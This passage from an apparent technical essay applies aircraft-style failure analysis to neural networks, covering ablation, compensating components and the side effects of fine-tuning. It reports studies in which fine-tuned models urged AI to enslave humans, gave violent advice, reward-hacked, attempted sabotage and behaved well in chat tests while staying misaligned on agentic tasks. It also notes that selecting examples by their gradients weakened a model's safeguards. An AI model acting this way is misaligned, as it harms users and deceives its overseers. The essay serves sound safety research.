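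Large error terms can also prevent researchers from tracing a behavior to its source. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for malware in scrambled capital letters, it refused, but they couldn't trace the refusal because almost every point in the graph on the scrambled text was an error term. The transcoder is likely to imitate the model worst on unusual inputs like this, which are often the ones safety analysts care about most.

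A graph also normally shows only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, which other features suppress when a question mentions a familiar name. To explain why the model wrongly answers a question, an analyst may need to know why these features were off, but the graph won't include them unless she already suspects they matter.

Most importantly for an interface list, each graph describes only one prompt. The attention patterns, error terms and active features can all change with the next prompt. An aircraft's wiring diagram shows a cable even when no current is flowing through it, but an attribution graph leaves out connections that the model did not use on that prompt. Graphs can therefore reveal interfaces to add to the list, but even a large collection of them can't show that the list is complete.

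Later work has made the method easier to use and extended it to other kinds of model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces the labour of grouping features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that also accepts images, but still builds a graph for each fixed prompt and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators. Building a graph for one of these generators took 46 minutes on average on a single processor, so graphs for 10,000 prompts would take 319 days. More processors would reduce that time, but someone would still have to interpret the graphs.

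### Ablation as a failure test

Ablation is the closest counterpart to a row in an FMEA. An analyst can ablate a part without understanding how it works, but must decide what "removing" it means. Researchers may set a part's output to zero, to its average over many texts, or to the value it takes on another prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that these are different doses of the same disturbance, and that researchers usually don't know which dose they are giving.

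Suppose a neuron outputs 6 when the model reads a certain true statement and 2 when it reads the matching false one. Setting the neuron to the midpoint, 4, removes the signal about which statement the model read. Setting it to 0 goes past the value for a false statement, so an analyst who zeroes the neuron to test a missing signal is testing an extreme one instead. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. Zeroing the neuron gives the true statement a dose of −2. It gives the false statement a dose of +2, which doubles the correct signal.

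FMEA deals with this by giving each way of failing its own row. An analyst could likewise test several doses for each part of a network, though this would take several times as much work. She would still not know how the rest of the network responds.

### Components that compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that the loss of a part may not show in a model's output. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

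If other layers didn't compensate, removing a layer should have lowered the preferred answer's score by at least that layer's direct contribution, and possibly by more, since the removal might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. In the illustrated examples, removing one attention layer caused a later one, layer 20, to contribute much more. Some later MLP layers that normally lowered the preferred answer's score also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so training with missing units can't explain the effect.

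The compensation was partial, so the score still fell on average. McGrath and colleagues also found that removing an attention layer left most later attention layers' contributions almost unchanged. This is encouraging for an analyst trying to contain a failure, although the analyst cannot tell from a layer's contribution to one answer everything that the layer passes to other functions.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures where the compensation comes from. When ten attention heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, compensation restored 0.97 points of the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and its rivals. Other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 points, and the rest came from heads that normally suppress the model's favoured answer and from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream. Compensation also appeared in another model when the researchers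 stored its weights at low precision, so it does not require removing a part completely.

Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation for much of this behaviour. They report that *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) had found compensation to be noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. In their view, a component that seems to step in after a failure was often already working against the removed part. They call it a counterweight and describe its contribution to the answer with a straight line:

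contribution = own contribution + γ × dose

A counterweight has a negative γ. If its own contribution is 0.5 and its γ is −1.5, it lowers the score by 1.0 in the intact model. Removing the signal it opposes reduces the dose to 0, and the counterweight then raises the score by 0.5. The component follows the same rule in both cases, although the change looks like a backup switching on.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons and watched 81 later directions. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the dose, 52 as counterweights and 16 by passing the signal on. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9 per cent of the response's range. In GPT-2 Small, seven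 of the ten attention heads the experiment could reach fitted the rule, all as counterweights.

This would help safety analysts, who could measure a counterweight with small disturbances before anything failed. Ahmad and colleagues could also estimate from the weights which directions would respond most strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. However, they chose the directions because the weights linked them to words for truth or falsehood, and they tested only one type of question in the four larger models. The straight line also stops fitting when the dose exceeds a full reversal of the signal. Their results therefore don't rule out backups that switch on only after a severe failure.

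### Two heads that hide each other

A toy example shows how compensation can make a test of single failures unreliable. Head A adds 1 to the score of the right answer. Head B, in a later layer, reads A's output and adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 1.

| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

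An analyst who removes heads A and B one at a time will correctly record "no effect" for each. She may then conclude that neither head matters, although removing both destroys the function. An aircraft can also still steer after losing one of its three hydraulic systems, but the engineer can see all three on the drawing and knows to check what happens if they fail together. The network analyst has no such drawing to show her that A and B should be tested together.

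The first failure can also stay hidden. If a developer damages head B while changing something else, the model will still pass the same tests but will have lost its backup. A later fault in head A would then remove the function completely.

Real networks can have more backups than this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. Three of them contribute most to supplying the right name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to". Earlier research had identified eight backup heads. When the researchers ranked the other heads by the effect of removing each one alone, a backup head ranked above a non-backup head only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When they first removed the three main heads and then ranked the rest by how much their importance had grown, the figure rose to 94 per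 cent.

### The cost of testing pairs

The obvious remedy is to remove parts in pairs, but a network with 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs. If one test takes a second, testing every part alone takes less than three hours, while testing every pair takes about 579 days. A developer with 1,000 machines could test every pair in about 14 hours, so this is expensive but possible.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical with more parts or larger groups. The same 10,000 parts form about 167 billion groups of three, which the 1,000 machines would need more than five years to test. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and testing every pair would take the machines about 14,000 years. Even testing every pair would not be enough for GPT-2 Small, because removing two of the three main heads leaves the third and all eight backups in place.

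An engineer would need far fewer tests for a machine with 10,000 physical parts. Suppose the parts are in 100 compartments of 100 parts each, which makes 495,000 pairs within compartments. If each part is also connected by a pipe or cable to five parts in other compartments, that adds 25,000 pairs. Because of this layout, the engineer has to consider only about 520,000 pairs, or 1 per cent of the roughly 50 million possible. She still has to look for shared causes and for events that cross compartments, but she can do this without testing every pair.

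*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a way to reduce the number of tests a network needs. The analyst chooses one function that matters for safety, removes the main parts that perform it and tests each remaining part again. With 10,000 parts, this takes roughly another 10,000 tests instead of 50 million. If the function still works, she removes the backups she has found and repeats the search. She must do this for every function she wants to protect, and each search can miss backups that operate only on prompts she didn't include.

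## Retraining one behaviour and checking the others

Developers rarely remove parts from a network they intend to use, but they often retrain one. A company that wants better legal drafting fine-tunes its model on legal drafts and expects the model's other behaviour to stay the same. The fourth requirement of subsystem analysis is that a change to one part leaves the analysis of the others valid. A developer who fine-tunes a model has no equivalent of an aircraft's layout to narrow down what she must recheck, and any weight she changes may also serve functions she didn't mean to affect.

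### Why training on one task changes another

Training measures a network's error with a number called the loss. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step on task A moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers A's loss:

new weights = old weights − η × g_A

Here g_A is the gradient of A's loss, and η is the step size, a small positive number. To estimate the effect on task B, multiply the change in each weight by the rate at which B's loss rises with that weight, and add up the results:

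change in B's loss ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

Training on A also improves B if the dot product of their gradients is positive, and makes B worse if it is negative. The dot product is sure to be zero only if the tasks share no weights, because then every weight has a zero in at least one of the two gradients. If they share weights, the positive and negative terms may cancel, but the next step starts from different weights, where they may not. Tasks normally share weights in networks with distributed representations, including those that use superposition.

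Suppose a tiny network has two weights, both equal to 1, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The loss is half the squared error. Task A has inputs of (1, 1) and a target of 3. The output is 2, so the error is −1 and the gradient, which is the error times the inputs, is (−1, −1). One step with η = 0.1 raises both weights to 1.1 and reduces A's loss from 0.5 to 0.32. Task B has inputs of (1, 0), so it shares only the first weight with A. The effect on B depends on its target:

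| B's target | B's gradient | Dot product | Predicted change in B's loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−1, 0) | 1 | −0.100 | −0.095 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | +0.005 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | +0.050 | +0.055 |

The middle row matters most to a developer who wants to preserve something her model already does well. B's output is exactly right before the step, so its gradient is zero and the formula predicts no change. Yet any change to the first weight makes B worse. The harm from one small step is tiny, but it accumulates. If training continues until task A is solved, both weights reach 1.5 and B's output is 1.5 instead of 1. An analyst could therefore measure no overlap between the gradients before a fine-tune and still find B damaged afterwards. If task A's inputs were (0, 1) instead, training would change only the second weight, and B would stay exactly right however long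 training lasted.

Retraining one behaviour doesn't always do much harm to others that share its weights. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n, which is roughly 0.0001 for the 67 million weights of the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Large side effects therefore suggest that something makes the gradients of different tasks line up.

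### Forgotten sums and edited facts

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) described an early case in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. They taught a small network to add one to other digits, then taught it to add two. As it learned the new sums, it lost the old ones. Researchers also call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but it mainly protects the tasks a developer thinks to include.

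Changing a single fact can also have side effects. ROME, a method from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), alters the weights of one layer so that a model says, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. In *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) found that such edits were less specific than the usual tests suggested. When the prompt mentioned the edited fact, the model could give wrong answers about other subjects, a fault that ordinary tests would not reveal.

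Edits can also change too little. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, found that models often failed to update facts that should follow from the edited one, such as which country a tower is in after an edit changes its city. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) report in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* that as edits accumulated, models lost earlier edits and general abilities, slowly at first and then abruptly.

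### Emergent misalignment

Forgetting makes a model worse at other tasks. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a different side effect, in which fine-tuning on a narrow dataset leads to broad harmful behaviour. They called this emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The requests did not ask for insecure code, and the examples contained no generally harmful advice.

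The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to Nature Asia's press summary, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0 per cent for the original. In some answers it called for artificial intelligence to enslave humanity, and in others it gave violent advice. Nature Asia also reports the effect in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

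Control models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Models fine-tuned on insecure code did not show it either if the user in the training examples had requested the code for a harmless educational purpose. The same kind of code can therefore have different side effects depending on the request, so a developer can't predict them from the code alone.

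Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After fine-tuning on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause misalignment. The effect was similar in a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, so the fine-tuning did more than erase that training.

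Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it examples to imitate. They used a grader that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example. They infer from this that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

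Anthropic tested a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without working properly. The researchers gave a model information about ways to do this and trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process. The model learned to cheat, and it also cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. After further safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out work.

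In an early study, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model scored 0 per cent on their main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. A score of zero on one test of emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning had no other side effects.

### Do the gradients line up?

If gradient overlap causes emergent misalignment, the gradients of insecure code should resemble those of harmful answers about other subjects. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues tested this in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), using a Qwen model and a Mistral model already fine-tuned on insecure code. They collected each model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. To save computation, they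 used only the gradients from the last four blocks of layers and compressed them.

In the Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5 per cent of the time. In the Qwen model, the figure was 60.4 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The overlap is therefore real, but weak in the Qwen model. Because both models were already misaligned, these figures don't show that a developer could have predicted the problem.

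Gradient overlap has been more useful for filtering training data. Reddy and colleagues describe how He and colleagues (2024) selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the success rate of attacks on a model's safeguards to over 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions, so a filter for harmful content would have missed them.

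Reddy and colleagues applied the idea to Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,343 training examples. They removed the 20 per cent whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers, then fine-tuned three small models on the rest. For comparison, they had a language model remove the 20 per cent it judged least safe from the text alone. The table shows how often an automated attack then succeeded:

| Model | All the data | Filtered by content | Filtered by gradient |
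|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Gradients clearly contain information about side effects that is hard to see in the text. But each model kept more than three-quarters of its original vulnerability, so the filter doesn't come close to isolating safety from the rest of the training.

### Small adapters and shared directions

Other explanations look for the cause in the activations. Much of this work uses LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, adds one simple piece to a weight matrix:

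new matrix = W + s × uvᵀ

Like the components in parameter decomposition, a rank-1 adapter reads one direction, v, and writes another, u, with a fixed scale s. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) showed that a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment, so a physically tiny change to the network can have very broad effects.

In a companion study, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found similar misalignment directions in models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets, and could use a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another. According to Reddy and colleagues, the same group later argued that a solution in which the bad behaviour is broad reaches a lower loss and is more stable than one that confines it to the training subject. If so, ordinary training will tend to find the broad solution even when the developer wants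 only a narrow change.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what such directions represent. They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activation had risen most. They strengthened these features in the original model and weakened the most promising ones in the misaligned models. Ten features had strong effects. The most important one activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

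They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character reduces the loss during fine-tuning by making bad car advice more likely, but it also makes that character's other behaviour more likely. On this account, the side effects follow associations in the training text, which would explain why they spread so far beyond cars.

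*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this idea directly. When researchers removed a persona subspace from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment did not appear. The model's average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the subspace to a model without this fine-tuning made it misaligned. The subspace partly overlapped with the direction for the model's normal assistant character, but correcting for this overlap did not change the result.

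Removing the same subspace from the weight gradients had no effect. This suggests that filtering one direction out of each training step may not prevent side effects. Training may produce the same activations through other changes to the weights.

### Shared shifts and shared attention heads

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured how fine-tuning shifted the activations for each prompt before the model began to answer. They subtracted the activations before fine-tuning from those afterwards, then tried to reconstruct the shifts for unrelated test prompts from the 128 main directions of the shifts for training prompts. The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real shifts, so fine-tuning had shifted the activations for both sets of prompts in similar ways.

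Before fine-tuning, some test prompts already had activations that overlapped with those of the training prompts. At a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84 per cent of the variation in how well the later shifts could be reconstructed, while overlap with random directions explained only 3 per cent. At the last layer the figures were 26 and 4 per cent, so the relationship depends heavily on the layer. Zhang and colleagues did not include harmless fine-tunes in this comparison, so the shared shift may be partly a general effect of fine-tuning rather than specific to misalignment.

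They also tested whether a different training schedule could avoid the side effects by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice with several schedules. They looked for a run that had learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. On the largest set of harmful questions, the biggest such advantage was 1.5 points on a 100-point alignment scale. For this dataset, the side effects depended far more on how much the model learned than on the schedule.

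In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and looked for parts that the copies shared. They put the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations towards misalignment. Of the 368 heads they tested, three ranked in the top five for all three copies.

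To check whether these heads affected behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model. As a control, they replaced random heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers before | After replacing top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
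| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving the heads' outputs from one copy to another reproduced 59 to 119 per cent of the original effect on the model's preference for harmful answers.

This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the problem, but they are not the whole cause, since 11 to 23 per cent of answers were still misaligned. The final test used only nine prompts, and all three fine-tunes started from the same model with similar training settings. The heads may just pass on a change made in earlier layers, so their location doesn't show which weights caused the misalignment.

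### One gauge for many effects

A shared cause makes a change harder to contain but may make it easier to detect. If many kinds of misalignment depend on a few directions, an analyst may be able to monitor those directions instead of testing every behaviour. A rank-1 adapter is the simplest case, because the amount it adds at each token is a single number. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more, so the analyst needs a measure that doesn't require knowing in advance where the change will be.

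The toxic persona feature is a promising candidate. Wang and colleagues could separate all the misaligned models they compared from the aligned ones by how much the feature's activation rose after fine-tuning. When they trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, the activation rose substantially with only 5 per cent bad data, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The activation also rose in the model that had learned to cheat on coding problems but passed the main misalignment test.

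But an alarm that detects known kinds of misbehaviour may miss others. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it more likely to state falsehoods. Other features, including some linked to sarcasm, affected how often it made factual errors. Wang and colleagues also knew what misbehaviour they were looking for. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic features were still in the top 100, but a person would have had to recognise that they mattered. A sparse autoencoder can also miss features, and training it again can produce a different set.

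A feature may become more active just because of the subject of the training data. Fine-tuning a model on medical advice, for example, will probably make its medical features more active even if the advice is sound. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a comparison designed to cancel out shifts caused by the subject, leaving those specific to the misaligned data. An analyst can use this comparison to reduce false alarms from the gauge.

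Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on test prompts before fine-tuning to predict how well it would answer them afterwards. These predictions could help an analyst choose which prompts to test first, though they explained only 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in alignment scores.

A compact cause therefore makes monitoring easier, but it doesn't satisfy the fourth requirement. The analyst has a reason to stop a fine-tune if the gauge rises, but a steady reading doesn't prove that her analysis of the other behaviours is still valid.

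### Is recovery as easy as it looks?

Some results suggest that a little retraining can reverse emergent misalignment but leave other misbehaviour behind. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code and almost eliminated misaligned answers after 120 examples. Correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced them to 0.5 per cent after 35 training steps. But some other forms of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had suppressed the misaligned answers better than the insecure coding that caused them.

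Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a reason to distrust such recoveries. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and the second round of risky advice did not bring the misalignment back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

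They conclude that apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for length. Their description of the results supports a narrower conclusion, because it still shows recovery soon after the lengths were matched. The correction most clearly affected how long the recovery lasted. The study used one model and mainly one dataset, but it is a useful warning that a superficial property of the training data can look like a lasting safety improvement.

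Rao and colleagues also failed to reproduce an internal sign of emergent misalignment that Turner and colleagues had reported, an abrupt change in the direction of a small adapter's weights as misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues found a similar spike in one round of training, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour, and later rounds had many spikes. This is evidence against using that signal to warn of misalignment. Rao and colleagues did not test the toxic persona feature, so their results don't show that it is unreliable.

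### Eight behaviours instead of one score

Most studies of emergent misalignment use a small set of questions and report one number. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called EMERGE that measures eight behaviours separately: deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), abusive content, dangerous content, hostility to humans, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has 3,202 test items and leaves out those on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, because if a model trained on bad medical advice gives worse medical advice, that is a direct result of the training rather than a side effect.

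Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a benign control on the same prompts with good answers. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60 per cent of answers before fine-tuning and 80 per cent afterwards, the shift is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. The controls had shifts close to zero, so the test prompts and ordinary fine-tuning could not explain the results. The following table shows averages for four of the models:

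| Model | Average shift | Deception | Dangerous content | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −1.7 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 points |

Gemma-4-31B looks nearly unaffected on average, but its deception shift is large, at 0.425. The formula makes the change look larger than it is, because models already scored between 46 and 70 per cent on deception before fine-tuning, so this shift would mean a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. That is still too much for a developer to ignore.

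The insecure-code dataset shows the same problem with using a single score. After fine-tuning on it, the eight models' average rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions from Betley and colleagues was 0.00, but discrimination shifted by 0.18. The original effect therefore did not appear in these models under this training setup, at least by the original measure, but a different side effect did. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on the eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

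The older score still gives a reasonable idea of how much a model has changed overall, since it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift. But it doesn't show which behaviours have changed, and a safety case usually makes claims about particular behaviours.

EMERGE used language models to judge most of the answers, and one person checked a sample of their judgements. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they couldn't tell how much the results vary between random seeds. Ministral-3-14B may have scored badly partly because it became less capable. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because the adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. If so, another fine-tuning method might change it more.

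### Checking a fine-tune

A developer can combine the precautions in these studies into one procedure:

1. **Record a baseline.** Before fine-tuning, test the original model on every behaviour that the safety case mentions. Keep the prompts, settings and judges the same for later tests.
2. **Train a benign control.** Use the same prompts, training settings and amount of data, but with answers known to be sound. Match the lengths and format of the answers. If possible, train both versions with several random seeds.
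3. **Test unrelated behaviours separately.** Leave out questions on the training subject, and report each behaviour instead of an average. Include agentic tasks if the model will use tools. Include prompts that resemble the training data in style, because Domingues and colleagues cite work on models that pass standard tests but misbehave when the context contains a trigger.
4. **Measure capability, coherence and refusals.** A confused model may give harmful answers because it no longer understands the questions, and a model that refuses everything may look safe.
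5. **Compare internal features.** Look for features that rose in the fine-tuned model but not in the control. Treat an unexpected rise as a reason for more tests, even if the model's answers still look normal.

Suppose a chain of garages fine-tunes a model on answers about car maintenance written by its mechanics. The control uses the same questions with answers from the original model, edited to a similar length. The invented results below show the percentage of answers with each fault, followed by a capability score:

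| Measure | Original | Control | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 50 | 51 | 66 |
| Sycophancy | 20 | 28 | 29 |
| Dangerous advice on other subjects | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Capability | 80 | 79 | 78 |

Deception barely rose in the control, so the mechanics' answers probably caused the rise. A general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation, because capability fell by only two points. Most of the rise in sycophancy also appears in the control, so the fine-tuning process or the questions probably caused it. The chain still has to deal with the sycophancy, because customers will use the fine-tuned model whatever the cause. The control helps the developer find a remedy, but the safety claim has to be based on the comparison with the original model.

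The difference in dangerous advice, 12 cases against eight in 400 answers from each model, could easily be chance. Even if a model gave no dangerous advice in 400 independent answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million independent answers without a failure. Repeated answers to the same few prompts provide weaker evidence, because they may all miss the same trigger.

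The developer should also repeat any ablation tests that the safety case relies on, because fine-tuning can damage a backup component without changing the model's answers.

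## Training a network so that its parts stay separate

Checking a fine-tuned model takes so much work because ordinary training doesn't divide the network into separate parts. Developers can try to create these divisions during training, much as engineers partition an aircraft computer's memory before running any programs. They can penalize connections, restrict which weights learn from which data, force most weights to zero, or divide each layer into experts that handle different tokens.

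### Charging for connections

Designers keep pipes and cables short because length adds weight and cost. In an ordinary neural network, the units have no location and connections carry no penalty, so training does not favor a few local connections over thousands of scattered ones.

Researchers first tried penalizing connections in evolved networks, which improve through variation and selection instead of gradients. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) reports that selecting for short connections as well as performance made networks more modular and better at their task. One test placed the inputs at random positions, so that inputs belonging to the same module were no longer neighbours. The networks still reached a performance score of 1.0 and a modularity score of 0.35. The modularity score is the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance.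 Penalizing the number of connections also worked, so modules can form even when the penalty ignores distance. A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), reports that the penalty also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. Without the penalty, networks did not do this even when the task was hierarchical.

*Seeing is Believing* (2023) brought the idea to gradient training under the name brain-inspired modular training. The method gives every neuron a position in space and adds a wiring charge to the loss:

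total loss = prediction loss + λ × sum over connections of (length × size of weight)

A weight of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.5 over a distance of one and 5 over a distance of ten, before the penalty is multiplied by λ. Training therefore tends to keep a long connection only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than the penalty it adds. The method also swaps neurons within a layer during training, which can bring neurons that work together closer to each other. *Growing Brains* (2023) applied the same penalty to a recurrent network trained on 20 tasks and found that groups of neighbouring neurons and groups with a shared function emerged together.

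Penalizing long connections between a network's parts during training is the closest counterpart to physical locality, because a neuron's position then gives some information about what it affects. But the penalty only discourages these connections, so an analyst still has to look for any that remain because they improved performance enough to outweigh it. If a developer later fine-tunes the network without the penalty, nothing discourages new ones.

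### Noise that makes mixing expensive

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) got modules to form without giving neurons a position. During training, they added random noise to each neuron's activation, with more noise for larger activations, as tends to happen in real neurons.

For example, suppose an output should depend only on x, but y also reaches it through two neurons, one contributing +10 and the other −10. The contributions cancel, so the output is correct despite the unwanted connections. If each neuron now has independent noise of 10 per cent, each adds an error of about 1, and together they add about 1.4. Training can then reduce this error by weakening the connections from y.

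The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. Without noise, or with noise of a fixed size, the network mixed the four inputs together. With noise that grew with activation, it formed four nearly separate channels. Qian and colleagues then replaced the noise with a penalty:

penalty = sum over connections of (weight² × activation of the sending neuron²)

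This also produced the channels, as did dropout, which disturbs active neurons most. The dropout result fits Filan and colleagues' finding that networks trained with dropout are more clustered.

The penalty also controlled where channels met. When the task required combining two inputs before computing the functions, the network combined them in the first layer and kept the channels apart afterwards. When the task required combining two results at the end, the network did so in the last layer. This would help an analyst because it confines the interface between channels to one layer that she can find.

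The main drawback is the amount of data required. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of training examples needed grows roughly as D × mᴰ, where D is the number of functions and m is the number of examples that one function needs. If m is 10, four functions need 40,000 examples and eight need 800 million, whereas a developer who already knew how the task divided could build that division into the network and might need only about 10. Stronger noise also gave cleaner modules but less accurate outputs. The task suited the method unusually well because its four functions had nothing in common, and few tasks that people give a language model divide so neatly.

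### Deciding where a network learns

Gradient routing starts from a function that the developer has named. She labels some of the training data and chooses which weights it may change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, which in its simplest form multiplies each gradient by a mask of ones and zeros:

new weights = old weights − η × mask × gradient

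In the two-weight network from the discussion of fine-tuning, ordinary training on task A, with inputs of (1, 1) and a target of 3, raised both weights from 1 to 1.5 and introduced an error on task B, which uses only the first weight. If the mask lets training on A change only the second weight, that weight rises to 2, which solves A without changing the output on B. The developer can then delete A by setting the second weight to zero, and B still works.

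However, only B is protected. A still uses the first weight, so if she later retrains B to output 2, A's output rises from 3 to 4.

Cloud and colleagues tried the method on a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", and routed their gradients to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those neurons and repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general web text. They then tried to restore the lost knowledge by retraining the model on two examples of biology text related to weapons.

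| Stage | Rise in loss on weapons-related biology | Rise in loss on general text |
|---|---|---|
| After deletion | 1.69 | 1.94 |
| After repair and retraining | 0.18 | 0.03 |

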